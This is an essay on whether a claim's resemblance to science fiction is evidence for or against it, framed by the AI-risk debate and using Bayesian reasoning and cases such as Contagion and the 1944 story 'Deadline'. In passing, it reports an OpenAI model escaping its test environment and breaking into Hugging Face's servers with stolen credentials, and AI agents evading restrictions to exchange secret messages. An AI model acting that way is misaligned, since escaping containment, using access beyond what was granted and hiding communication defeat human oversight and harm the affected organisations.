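# Whether a Claim's Appearance in Science Fiction Is Evidence About Its Truth

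## What the science fiction argument says and how to test it

People often judge a claim about future technology by its resemblance to science fiction. Some think a claim is probably false because it sounds like the plot of a film. Others think the resemblance makes a claim more likely to be true, since writers described space flight and atomic weapons before either existed. People make both arguments about AI risk, the claim that advanced artificial intelligence may escape human control and do catastrophic harm.

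Warnings from inside the industry revived the old dispute over AI risk in September 2026, according to the Associated Press report *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026). Two former safety researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said publicly that the danger to humanity was getting too little attention. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cautioned that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Commentators on both sides of the dispute referred to movies.

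### The argument in both directions

The dismissal is plainest in an earlier exchange. In an article for the socialist magazine *Jacobin* that mentioned AI risk, the journalist Garrison Lovely defended longtermism, the view that the far future should heavily influence what people do now. Nathan Robinson, editor of the left-wing magazine *Current Affairs*, objected. A blogger who replied in *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument Against AI Risk* took Robinson's main objection to be that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and reported that he likes to call it a "hypothetical computer monster".

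The blogger answered by applying the same argument to dangers that Robinson does believe in. Warming of more than five degrees and nuclear war both sound like science fiction, yet nobody on the left concludes that they deserve no worry. This is a good reply to a rule that people may ignore whatever resembles science fiction, but a weaker reply to Robinson. He could say that warheads exist and warming has been measured, while nobody has built a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. The blogger suspects that Robinson holds a similar view, that a superintelligence might be dangerous but there is no reason to expect one. The rest of the reply mostly answers that objection with surveys and forecasts, and no longer discusses fiction. (The blogger is careless with the surveys, quoting 5% for outcomes as bad as human extinction and later giving the experts' average as 10%.)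 Robinson does think AI can cause harm. In *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, he interviewed Lovely about the damage it could do and why companies cannot regulate themselves.

In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, published in The Patriot Post in September 2026, the columnist Rich Lowry wrote that we are not "living in the plot of *The Terminator*", the 1984 film in which a military computer system, Skynet, starts a nuclear war against humanity. But he grants that science fiction is sometimes prescient, and he credits Philip K. Dick, Aldous Huxley and Arthur C. Clarke with insight into the future. He argues that their successes do not make this particular story true. That is correct, but it does not show that the story is false, and he gives other reasons for rejecting it. He cannot see how a hostile AI would physically kill everyone, and he thinks people could presumably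 unplug or contain it. He also argues that people, having watched *The Terminator*, are unlikely to hand an AI the nuclear arsenal.

The opposite inference became prominent that July, after an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, Kellman and Bahr (2026) wrote that Skynet, pure speculation in its day, now "looks more like a forecast". They quoted James Cameron, who wrote the screenplay, saying in a 2024 video that the Skynet problem "is an actual thing". Two months later, *Cineplexity* (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026), a film discussion on American public radio, ran under a headline that Hollywood "saw it coming". In November, *Listen* (2026), an account of a podcast interview with the technology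 critic Tristan Harris, ran under a headline that AI was already showing "Sci-Fi Behaviors That Always End Bad".

Kellman and Bahr hedge their comparison by saying that Skynet as the films depict it is not imminent. They also doubt that Cameron meant to sound an alarm, and they repeat the legend that the idea came to him in a fever dream. The two cases are also only loosely alike, since in the films a self-aware network kills three billion people and sends cyborgs back in time, whereas the program at Hugging Face broke into some servers. People also dispute how much the break-in shows about AI risk. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's point that the usual safeguards were off and that engineers had mistakenly left the model a route to the internet. The break-in would show just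 as much about that risk if Cameron had never written the films.

### Four things "that's science fiction" can mean

Part of the trouble is that the phrase covers several different remarks:

- A story depicts it.
- People got the idea from a story.
- Nothing outside stories supports it yet.
- It is too strange to believe.

The talk of forecasts and of Hollywood's foresight rests on depiction alone. Some story contains the thing, whoever thought of it first.

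The claim that people got the idea from a story needs historical evidence. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes a version of this claim in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He traces fears of AI to nuclear war and to the films that followed 1945, among them *On the Beach*, *Fail Safe* and *Godzilla*, whose common theme of uncontrolled science "continues to shape thinking in unhelpful ways". Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, describes the Bay Area's long-term fears to her guest as "sort of informed by science fiction as opposed to engineering". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, instead blames the AI industry.

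A story can depict a danger without being the source of people's belief in it. *Fail Safe* depicts a nuclear war, but people already knew from Hiroshima that nuclear weapons were dangerous. It is also risky to infer where a belief came from by how people talk about it. The cryptographer Matthew Green complained of AI safety people "who saw Terminator too many times", and the political scientist Daniel Drezner took up the complaint. Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* explains the film references by the availability heuristic, the habit of reasoning from the examples that come to mind most easily. History has few cases of a new technology threatening everyone, so people borrow cases from fiction. One of his examples is the investor Ian Hogarth, who compared the race to build advanced AI to both *Jurassic Park* and risky virus research in the same essay.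 If Drezner is right, a speaker who mentions Skynet may only be illustrating a belief she holds on other grounds.

When people call a claim science fiction to mean that nothing outside stories supports it, we can check by looking at the evidence. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) praises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as entertaining science fiction and as a call to take AI risk seriously. But he finds its account of how an AI would kill every human weak, and says he has never seen anyone in their camp do better. This objection is to the book's argument, and would apply equally if the book didn't read like fiction. Senator Bernie Sanders uses the phrase in the same sense, but to defend a claim. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) describes how more than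 a thousand OpenAI agents got around their restrictions and sent one another secret messages, and insists "This is not science fiction," meaning that it happened.

Strangeness is harder to define. The blogger who answered Robinson overstates the case in holding that any prediction about the future will sound like science fiction, since a forecast of slightly cheaper batteries does not. But the blogger is right that a program that writes fluent prose would have sounded like science fiction to anyone who grew up before home computers. How strange a claim feels mostly reflects how far it is from past experience. That distance can be a good reason to start out doubtful, but someone who has already taken it into account should not doubt the claim further because it sounds like a movie.

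Whether science fiction is evidence is therefore a question about depiction and origin. Answering it takes a little probability.

### Credence, odds and the likelihood ratio

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Odds express the same thing as the ratio of the probability that the claim is true to the probability that it is false. Suppose someone has weighed what she knows about a claim about a future technology, but has not yet considered science fiction, and her credence is 10%. Her odds are 1 to 9. The 10% figure was chosen for easy arithmetic and is not an estimate of AI risk.

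Now she learns something new. How far it should move her depends on the likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule, a form of Bayes's theorem, is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

| Likelihood ratio | New odds | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 to 18 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 to 9 | 18.2% |
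| 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

A ratio of 1 means that the observation is not evidence either way. For example, if a dog barks every night whether or not there is a burglar, its barking is not evidence about whether there is one.

Someone who cites a story as evidence for the claim it depicts needs a likelihood ratio above 1, meaning that such stories are more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Someone who cites the same story against the claim needs a ratio below 1, so they cannot both be right. Neither can settle the matter by pointing to examples. A list of films that came true bears on only half of the ratio, because it leaves out how often writers depict things that never happen.

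Suppose, again with invented figures, that the probability of writers producing a story about rebellious machines is 98% if the claim is true and 95% if it is false. The ratio is 98/95, or about 1.03, which raises the credence from 10% to 10.3%. If the two figures were swapped, the credence would fall from 10% to 9.7%. Even if the story were certain to exist if the claim is true, a 95% chance of its existing if the claim is false would limit the rise to 10.5%. An observation that is very likely whether or not a claim is true cannot support the claim by much.

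The answer depends on exactly what was observed. Any dramatic claim is almost certain to appear in some story. It is less certain that a writer will get the mechanism right in detail forty years early, and the likelihood ratio for that observation could be quite different.

### How a story and a fact could be connected

To estimate the ratio, we need to know why a claim's truth and its appearance in fiction might be correlated. The possible causes can be drawn as a diagram with six boxes: the claim's truth, the science of the day, the demands of drama, the story, people's belief, and the arguments for and against the claim. An arrow from one box to another means that the first helps cause the second. The arrows run as follows.

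- From the science of the day to the story, because writers read about research and build plots on it.
- From the science of the day to the claim's truth, because engineers develop the later technology out of that research.
- From the demands of drama to the story, because audiences want conflict and somebody to root for.
- From the science of the day to the arguments, and from the arguments to people's belief.
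- From the story to people's belief, directly or by way of the arguments, as when a plot prompts someone to work out whether the thing could happen.
- From people's belief to the claim's truth, because people build, fund, forbid or guard against what they believe in.

A future event cannot cause a past story, so the break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 had no influence on what Cameron wrote in the early 1980s. If stories and later facts are correlated, the correlation must arise in one of two ways. A common cause may make both the story and the real development more likely, and the science of the day is the obvious candidate. Or the story may influence later events through the people who read or watch it, and perhaps through AI models that developers train on it.

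Those effects can make a story's events more likely or less likely. An engineer may set out to build something she loved in a novel as a child. But if Lowry is right about the nuclear arsenal, *The Terminator* has made its own plot less likely by frightening people into keeping the machine away from the missiles.

Selection can also create the appearance of a correlation. A journalist who looks for a matching film after an incident will find one, even if none of the causal arrows in the diagram explains the match.

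### Screening off, explaining away and the genetic fallacy

Three more ideas from the theory of evidence make the diagram usable. The first is that one fact screens off another from a claim when, once the first fact is known, the second no longer changes the claim's probability. For example, a woman sees her neighbor leave the house with an umbrella and takes it as a sign of rain. If she then reads the forecast and learns that the neighbor was relying on it too, the umbrella gives her no further evidence of rain. The same applies to a novel if the novelist knew only what researchers had published. A reader who knows that research learns nothing more from the novel about whether what it depicts will happen.

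The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin when the origin does not bear on its truth. Suppose a man believes that his train leaves at 9:10 because he looked at the timetable for the wrong day. His mistake does not show that the train leaves at another time, since it may leave at the same time all week. He has lost his reason for the belief and should go back to whatever he would have thought without it. Similarly, if the legend of Cameron's fever dream is true, his film is not expert testimony about computers, but that is no reason to think computers are safe. Lewis does not quite commit the fallacy. He first says that the people who warn about AI are wrong, citing a string of earlier panics that came to nothing, and brings in the films only to explain why they believe AI is dangerous. His history of the belief therefore cannot count as a further reason to reject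 it.

Explaining away happens when learning that one sufficient cause was present weakens an observation's support for another possible cause. Suppose it rains on 10% of nights, a sprinkler runs on 30% of nights regardless of the weather, and either will soak the grass. Finding the grass wet in the morning raises the probability that it rained from 10% to 27%. If the owner then remembers that he left the sprinkler on, the probability drops back to 10%.

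It drops back to 10%, where the person started, and no further. Learning that the sprinkler ran cancels the support that the wet grass gave to rain, but it isn't evidence that the night was dry. The demands of drama play the role of the sprinkler. If they are enough to explain why writers keep producing murderous machines, the existence of those stories stops counting in favor of AI risk. To lower her estimate further, a skeptic has to show something more. Her original 10% might have been too high because vivid plots had already influenced her, an error that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls good-story bias. Or what makes a good plot might tend to make a bad prediction, so that writers pick things that will not happen.

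## How writers choose what to depict

Unlike a forecaster, a novelist wants a plot with conflict, characters whose choices matter and an outcome that readers cannot guess. Readers give up on a book they find absurd, so the plot must seem possible, but it does not have to be likely. In Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction They Grew Up on Real*, the novelist Charles Stross writes that science fiction writers are trying to earn a living and that "any foresight is strictly coincidental". He adds that they recycle one another's material. Fifty films about rebellious machines are therefore not fifty independent opinions, since most of them may descend from a few early ones.

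### Drama and plausibility

Writers depict only some of the things that might happen. Let s(d, p) be the chance that some writer depicts a scenario with drama d and plausibility p, where plausibility is how likely the scenario looks to writers, given what they know. A claim's drama depends on its content. A war against machines is exciting whether or not one is coming, and anyone who understands the claim already knows how dramatic it is. So the claim's truth can affect the chance of a story only through p.

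If writers pay no attention to plausibility, s depends on d alone, and the likelihood ratio is

s(d) / s(d) = 1.

If writers choose what to depict because it is exciting, regardless of whether it is true, a claim's appearance in a story is no evidence either way. Exciting claims might be true more or less often than dull ones, but a reader could take that into account without consulting fiction.

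### Good-story bias

The filter can still mislead people who forget about it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) supposed that people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films and novels. If so, scenarios that make good stories will feel more familiar than they should, and people will overrate how likely they are. He called this good-story bias. His example was sudden human extinction, with no warning and no other civilization to take over. He thought this might be much more probable than human heroes driving off monsters or robot warriors. But it would be no fun to watch, so hardly anyone films it, and people may think it too far-fetched to take seriously.

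Bostrom's remedy is to lower credence in dramatic hypotheses and raise it in boring ones. He expected this to shift probability from some ways humanity could end to others, and possibly to increase the total probability that it ends.

The total could rise, as in this invented example. A filmgoer gives a 6% probability to a long war against machines, 1% to a defeat too quick for anyone to resist, and 93% to no catastrophe. She decides that films have doubled her figure for the war and cut her figure for the quick defeat to a fifth of what it should be. She halves the first, multiplies the second by five, and rescales all three figures to add up to 100%. Her total for catastrophe rises from 7% to 7.9%.

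But a dull success, such as engineers testing a system for six years and finding that it works, is also hard to make into a film people would pay to see. If she decides that films have halved the weight she gives that outcome too, she doubles the 93 before rescaling, and the total falls to 4.1%. So the direction of the correction depends on which dull outcome films have led her to underweight most. Bostrom put the whole bias forward as a supposition and did not measure which outcome it affects most. He also called the evidence on how people misjudge risk ambiguous.

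He also noticed a bias toward happy endings, with *Dr. Strangelove* and *On the Beach* as exceptions. Even in those two, the characters have time to argue about what is coming, whereas characters facing a superintelligence that won in an afternoon would have nothing to do.

Writers who choose subjects for their drama can overlook whole technologies. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prediction*, early writers were so taken with the dramatic possibilities of the robot that they hardly noticed the computer until computers were becoming commonplace. A robot can move around and chase people, which makes it easier to build a scene around than a 1950 computer.

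The AI catastrophe familiar from films is therefore a long war against machines with bodies, which humans can win. In Bostrom's example, by contrast, someone asks a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Good-story bias is a reason to give less credence to the war, but much less clearly a reason to give less credence to Bostrom's scenario. A skeptic could fairly answer that his scenario is gripping too, and that any catastrophe makes a better story than a slow rise in productivity.

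### Detail, and where the question came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose recent book Marcus praised as entertaining science fiction, was already complaining about film comparisons in 2007. In his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he wrote that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, the first thing he heard was a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

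He accepts Bostrom's point about drama but thinks that correcting for it would not be enough, because a novelist has to pick one outcome even where a forecaster would give probabilities for several. To show how unreadable a novel full of probabilities would be, he writes a parody in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% probability and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45% probability.

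Each detail a writer adds makes the complete plot less probable. If a plot has ten details, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Yet readers tend to find a story more believable when it has more detail. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, and Yudkowsky reviews the experiments on it in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. In the best known, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Of 88 students, 89% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

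The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, but no such reading was possible in another experiment. A die had four green faces and two red ones, and students would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls. Of 125 students, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can never appear without it. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a break in US-Soviet relations in 1983 than another group gave to the break alone.

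A film that shows exactly how the machines take over can therefore make AI catastrophe feel more likely than a bare statement of the danger would, although the bare statement covers the film's version and every other. The reverse mistake is to refute the film and think that the danger has gone. Lowry is right that we are not living in the plot of *The Terminator*, but that rules out one plot. People underestimate how quickly separate possibilities add up. The chance that at least one of seven independent events will happen, each with a probability of 10%, is 52%. (This helps only if the separate chances are not tiny. Seven routes to disaster at 0.1% each come to about 0.7%.)

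In the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky also objects to letting a film supply the question. He argues that someone who starts by asking whether AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has jumped to a "100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence needed to single it out. One bit is enough evidence to double the odds.

A smaller case is easier to follow. Suppose that futures with advanced AI can differ in 20 yes-or-no respects, such as whether the machines have bodies and whether they keep any humans alive. That makes 2²⁰ combinations, or 1,048,576. A film settles all 20. If the combinations are equally likely to begin with, the odds on the film's version are about one to a million. Now let evidence for it come in:

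| Bits of evidence | Odds on the film's version | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,048,575 | 0.0001% |
| 18 | about 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 20 | about 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 25 | about 32 to 1 | 97% |

Nearly all the evidence needed is in the first 18 bits, which make the possibility worth discussing. A person who asks "Will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" has started near the third row with no evidence and let a screenwriter choose the topic. Yudkowsky complains that the film makes people think about robot armies and who will win, and forget to ask how many different kinds of mind an AI might have.

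This objection is good against anyone whose only reason for considering a danger is that she saw it in a film. It has less force against the general claim that AI may escape human control and do catastrophic harm. That claim leaves most of the 20 questions open, so it needs far fewer bits, and people may have evidence for it that doesn't come from films.

One of Yudkowsky's own anecdotes shows that "fallacy" in the essay's title is a little too strong. During a discussion about whether brain-computer interfaces would make people much smarter, somebody cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel who had such an interface and did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was arguing about a fictional character. He decided that he could properly have said that Vinge chose to write the character that way, for reasons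 that may or may not have had to do with Vinge's best forecast. He allows that choice "an appropriate weight of evidence". How much weight it deserves depends on what the writer knew and how far he let that knowledge guide the plot.

### *Contagion* and Covid-19

The makers of the 2011 pandemic film *Contagion* tried to draw on scientific knowledge. Its writer, Scott Z. Burns, told The Irish Times, in *The things my movie Contagion got wrong*, that every scientist he consulted had said a pandemic was a matter of when, not if. He and the director, Steven Soderbergh, worked with scientific advisers on the virus. According to *Microbial pathogens in the movies*, they combined two real viruses to make it as lethal as Nipah, a virus carried by bats, and as contagious as mumps.

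A few weeks into the Covid-19 pandemic, the virologist Robert Garry compared it with the film in *Contagion (the movie) Reconsidered In The Time of COVID-19*. His figures for Covid-19 are early estimates.

| | The film's virus | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bat virus combined with a pig virus | Partly from bat viruses |
| Deaths among the infected | Over 20% | About 0.5% |
| Course | Death about four days after infection | Symptoms after five or six days on average, sometimes weeks in hospital |
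| Spread | Touching contaminated objects | Mainly droplets in the air |

*Suspicious minds*, an article on distrust in outbreak films, puts the death rate in *Contagion* at 25% to 30%. The film was right that a new virus could pass from bats to people and spread around the world, as the scientists had told Burns. Its errors about the disease usually made it work better on screen. Garry says that no virus kills as fast as the one in the film. A contaminated bowl of nuts at a casino bar is also easier to show on screen than airborne spread.

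The film's ending also suited the screen, but it was too optimistic. A vaccine ends the pandemic, and people line up for it. McGuire (2021), in *COVID-19, Contagion, and Vaccine Optimism*, points out that this is a more satisfying ending than a virus slowly running out of people to infect, and that the film leaves out the people who would not get vaccinated. Ian Lipkin, one of the advisers, told the Irish newspaper that the American infectious disease official Anthony Fauci had told him a vaccine would never come that quickly. Burns said nothing in his research had suggested a government response as inadequate as the real American one.

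A viewer in 2011 who allowed for the demands of drama in *Contagion* should have expected a milder disease and a longer, more quarrelsome pandemic than the film showed. If she had dismissed the whole film as invention, she would have rejected what the virologists believed along with what the plot required. One film cannot show how often this happens, and people went back to this one because a pandemic had arrived.

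### "Deadline" and the common cause

The best-known case of writers getting the science right is a short story that brought an investigator to a magazine's office. In 1943 Cleve Cartmill, a minor writer, suggested a story about a super-bomb to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*. Campbell had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and liked to show off his technical knowledge. *Beyond “Deadline”* (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017) reports that he wrote back that researchers had already separated pounds of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, but were afraid to bring it together in case the explosion did not stop. In several more letters he explained how to build a bomb.

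Cartmill put the letters into the story almost word for word. The passage that Lobner quotes in *Deadline – Espionage or Innocent Coincidence?* even repeats the phrase about "quantities measured in pounds". "Deadline" appeared in the issue for March 1944, while the Manhattan Project was secretly building the real bomb. An agent of the "Seilla" goes behind enemy lines to destroy the bomb of the "Sixa". (The names are easier to read backwards.)

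On March 8 an officer of the Army's Counter-Intelligence Corps arrived unannounced at Campbell's office. Investigators also questioned an engineer at Bell Labs, who called the story "childish", and another science fiction writer, who called it "quite accurate". Both said it contained only public information. Cartmill first insisted that he had written the story from general knowledge, but handed over Campbell's letters when an agent confronted him. An intelligence officer at Oak Ridge, where the project was enriching uranium, concluded that even if the facts were public, collecting them in one place endangered security.

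In *Death dust, 1941*, the historian of nuclear weapons Alex Wellerstein (2014) explains why there was no leak to find. Physicists had discovered fission by 1939 and were discussing chain reactions in public a few months later. By the early 1940s, science journalists regularly wrote about atomic bombs. Bunk's *How Literature Predicted and Portrayed the Atom Bomb* quotes an exchange from "Deadline" in which one character asks whether another has heard of U-235, and the other replies, "Who hasn't?" Campbell also had some private help. In a January 1940 letter, which a reader posted beneath Wellerstein's article, he described spending half a day talking to nuclear researchers at Columbia University.

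The same physics led the government to build a bomb and Campbell to commission a story about one, so the two had a common cause. The story was therefore evidence that such a bomb was possible, at least for a reader who knew no physics. A physicist who had followed the journals before the war would have learned nothing from it, having already read the research behind it.

Wellerstein finds, however, that "Deadline" is right about U-235 but mostly wrong in its specifics. Nobody had pounds of separated U-235 in the summer of 1943. In 1941, Campbell had been just as excited about radioactive "death dust" as a weapon, but no army used it in the war, and fans remember the bomb instead.

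Not every successful prediction shares a cause with the fact it matches. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds it more surprising that Robert Cromie imagined atomic destruction in *The Crack of Doom* in 1895, ten years before Einstein's equation linking mass and energy. Cromie's plot required a way for a mad scientist to destroy the Earth, and writers who want an enormous explosion will sometimes imagine one that turns out to be possible.

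### What the story adds to a 10% credence

The running example can now take in writers who read some science. All the figures are invented. Suppose that when an exciting claim looks implausible to writers, the chance that somebody depicts it anyway is 80%, and that when it looks plausible the chance is 95%. Suppose also that two thirds of true claims look plausible beforehand, and one third of false ones. Then

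- chance of a story if the claim is true = 0.80 + 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.90
- chance of a story if the claim is false = 0.80 + 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.85

The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1.06 to 9, and the credence rises from 10% to about 10.5%.

The research is much stronger evidence than the story. If the claim seems plausible to a reader who has looked at the research, the likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/3, or 2, and her credence rises from 10% to 18.2%. If the claim seems implausible, the ratio is 1/2 and her credence falls to 5.3%. In both cases, the story gives her no further evidence once she has taken the research into account.

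A story is better evidence for a dull claim than for one about murderous machines, because a novelist who spends a chapter on something tedious probably had a reason to believe it. If writers depict a dull claim 1% of the time when it looks implausible and 10% of the time when it looks plausible, the chance of a story is 7% if the claim is true and 4% if it is false. The ratio is 1.75, so a story raises a prior probability of 10% to 16.3%.

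### Whether interesting futures are likelier

An opposite suggestion is that a future is more likely if it would make an interesting story. The argument is that storytelling is a way of modeling the world, and writers have long experience of what proud or frightened people do next, so the ending that feels right may be the most likely one. This would be worrying for AI. If a novel followed a small group of people who foresaw that a machine without morals would destroy humanity and decided to build a good one first, many readers would expect them to build the machine they feared.

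The suggestion is strongest when the plot depends on human behavior. *Contagion* has a blogger who sells a worthless cure, and Garry saw plenty of people like him on the internet in 2020. But anyone who knows some history already knows of quacks and overconfident inventors, and can reason from them directly. The same opening also allows other good endings. The machine might fall in love with one of its makers, or a rival company might steal the design. A forecaster who trusts her sense of story still has to choose among these endings without evidence about the world to show which choice is right.

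The idea would not be hard to test. Researchers could disguise turning points from history, ask people who do not recognize them which outcome would make the best story, and compare the answers with ordinary forecasts made from the same facts. Remembering cases where life resembled a novel is not an adequate test, because historians and journalists prefer a good story too. Two of the cases above count against the idea, since the robot was more dramatic than the computer, and a virus that kills in four days was more dramatic than one that keeps people in hospital for weeks.

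Writing in the science fiction magazine Locus in 2009, the scholar Gary Westfahl traced failed predictions in old science fiction to seven fallacies, such as the assumption that everyone in the future will be rich enough to afford any technology they want. He proposed that a current prediction that rests on one of these fallacies is almost certainly wrong. If he were right, a skeptic about AI risk would have a likelihood ratio below 1 for claims that fit the pattern. But Westfahl looked only at failures, and the ratio also depends on how often predictions that came true rested on the same fallacies.

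## How often depicted developments have come true

Westfahl collected only failed predictions, but collecting only successful ones is more common. The Marginalian's *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future* (2014) credits the writers with a "formidable track record". Arthur C. Clarke described something like the iPad in 1968, Isaac Asimov foresaw people learning online, and Douglas Adams came up with an electronic book. The article also cites Ray Bradbury, who expected humans to get to Mars, though only robots have reached it so far. Its fifth example is Jules Verne's submarine *Nautilus*, from a novel of 1870, but The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction points out that working submarines had existed since at least the eighteenth century.

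Even five perfect examples would be subject to survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a group by the members that lasted. Journalists revisit stories about gadgets that now exist, but have little reason to mention stories about gadgets that don't. Smithsonian magazine's *The Many Futuristic Predictions of H.G. Wells That Came True* begins by setting aside three things that have not come true, or not yet: a time machine, an invisible man and a Martian invasion of southern England. Those are the subjects of *The Time Machine*, *The Invisible Man* and *The War of the Worlds*, so the list leaves out Wells's most famous novels.

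According to Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future*, Isaac Asimov denied having any power of prophecy and liked to tell people about his story "Everest", which predicted that no climber would ever reach the summit. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay did so in 1953. Scientific American's *Science Fiction* jokes that the genre has anticipated many breakthroughs, "many of which never happened".

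### Death rays, computers and space flight

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, which last updated its entry on prediction in September 2025, says the most widespread false belief about the genre is that it tries to predict. It still gives a good list of successes. Wells described tanks in 1903 and aerial bombing in 1908. In a 1948 novel for teenagers, Robert Heinlein imagined everyone carrying a pocket phone. That same year, the novelist Nevil Shute, an aeronautical engineer, wrote about metal fatigue in aircraft shortly before it caused several planes to crash. The encyclopedia concludes that the list "proves very little", because for every correct prediction a dozen were wrong, or were right only if one stretches the facts. Taken literally, that is a hit rate of about 8%, though it is based on an expert's impression rather than a count.

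Counting death rays as a successful prediction stretches the facts. The pulp magazines of the 1930s were full of them, and armies can now use laser beams as weapons, but the encyclopedia calls this a rather dubious vindication. The stories were right only if the prediction is read as beam weapons in general, rather than the particular ray they described.

With computers, writers failed by omission. They overlooked computers in favor of robots, and they missed the transistor, the invention that drove the computer's spread. They did catch up, and in 1965 Frederik Pohl gave his characters a "joymaker", a portable device that works as a telephone, credit card, alarm clock and reference library. Anyone searching old stories for successful predictions will find the joymaker, but will not come across the transistor because no story depicted it.

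Space flight is the best case for taking fiction seriously. It was the genre's central dream when respectable scientists regularly argued that it was impossible, and a reader who believed the magazines over those scientists would have been right. (The stories may also have helped to win public support for the space program.) But most of the details were badly wrong. Private companies built most of Heinlein's early Moon rockets, and in *Rocket Ship Galileo* (1947) teenage boys did much of the work in a backyard. The encyclopedia names only one writer, William Tenn, who expected giant government institutions to run the program. Many writers who described the first landing didn't foresee that people on Earth would watch it on television, though at least three stories, the earliest from 1918, included this. Verne's characters set off for the Moon from a place in Florida very close to Cape Canaveral,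 which the encyclopedia attributes to coincidence.

The broad claim came true although the plots did not, as one would expect if every added detail makes a story less probable. How accurate a story seems also depends on when it is judged. Private companies now build large rockets, so someone judging Heinlein's predictions today might rate them as more accurate than someone in 1969 would have.

### Catalogs that start from stories

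Several people have tried to catalog science fiction ideas instead of relying on anecdotes. Genrich Altshuller, a Soviet engineer who also wrote science fiction as Genrikh Altov, made the earliest large attempt. In *The Power of Fantasy*, he says that he began a registry of science fiction ideas in 1964 and sorted them into 12 classes, 75 subclasses, 406 groups and 2,360 subgroups. He says the analysis shows when a fictional idea succeeds and when it does not, but he does not report what share of the ideas came true. SF Encyclopedia's *Altov, Genrikh* describes the registry as mammoth and unpublished.

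Altshuller was also generous about what the stories had achieved. He cites a West German patent on bringing a small asteroid to Earth to mine it, and says that Verne and the Soviet novelist Aleksandr Beliaev should be its co-inventors. Nobody has mined an asteroid that way, and the patent shows only that an engineer and two novelists had the same idea, not that it works.

Not Boring's *Sci-Fi Idea Bank* is a spreadsheet of ideas taken from Technovelgy, a website that collects inventions from fiction. It has columns for whether each idea has been built, by whom, and when. The first row is weightlessness, from Johannes Kepler's *Somnium* of 1634, and it is unclear what building weightlessness would mean.

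Maibakh's recent *Technologies of the Future in Post-1990 Science Fiction*, from HSE University in Moscow, presents a database of more than 1,300 products from more than 100 works by authors from 17 countries. Each book had to be popular by at least two of six measures, such as awards, bestseller lists or a print run of 100,000. A language model extracted the technologies from each book, a hundred pages at a time, and researchers then checked and coded them by hand.

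The database scores each product from 1 (least likely to be implemented) to 5 (already implemented), so the averages mix forecasts of feasibility with facts about what exists and can't be read as a track record. Media technologies average 4.03. Michael Crichton leads the novelists with 3.94 over 16 products, while Neal Stephenson, who supplied 105, isn't in the top five. The model was also instructed to use only the book itself, and a novel from 1995 contains no evidence of what engineers built in 2015. The human coders may have corrected for this, but they could not have turned a feasibility score into an outcome. Maibakh lists marking which products have been implemented as future work.

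Maibakh nevertheless describes the highest-scoring fields as those where science fiction has best predicted real technological change. A payment app in a 2015 novel would score well because payment apps already existed, even though the novelist had predicted nothing. The team chose books from after 1990 partly to study predictions that had not yet come true, which is sensible for a project meant to give planners ideas but a poor way to measure accuracy.

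### What the writers said in their own voices

There are better numbers on how often the writers' non-fiction predictions came true. They measure something different, because Asimov was saying what he expected in his essays, while in his novels he was also trying to keep people reading. But if writers predict badly even when they are trying to be right, it would be surprising if their plots were more accurate.

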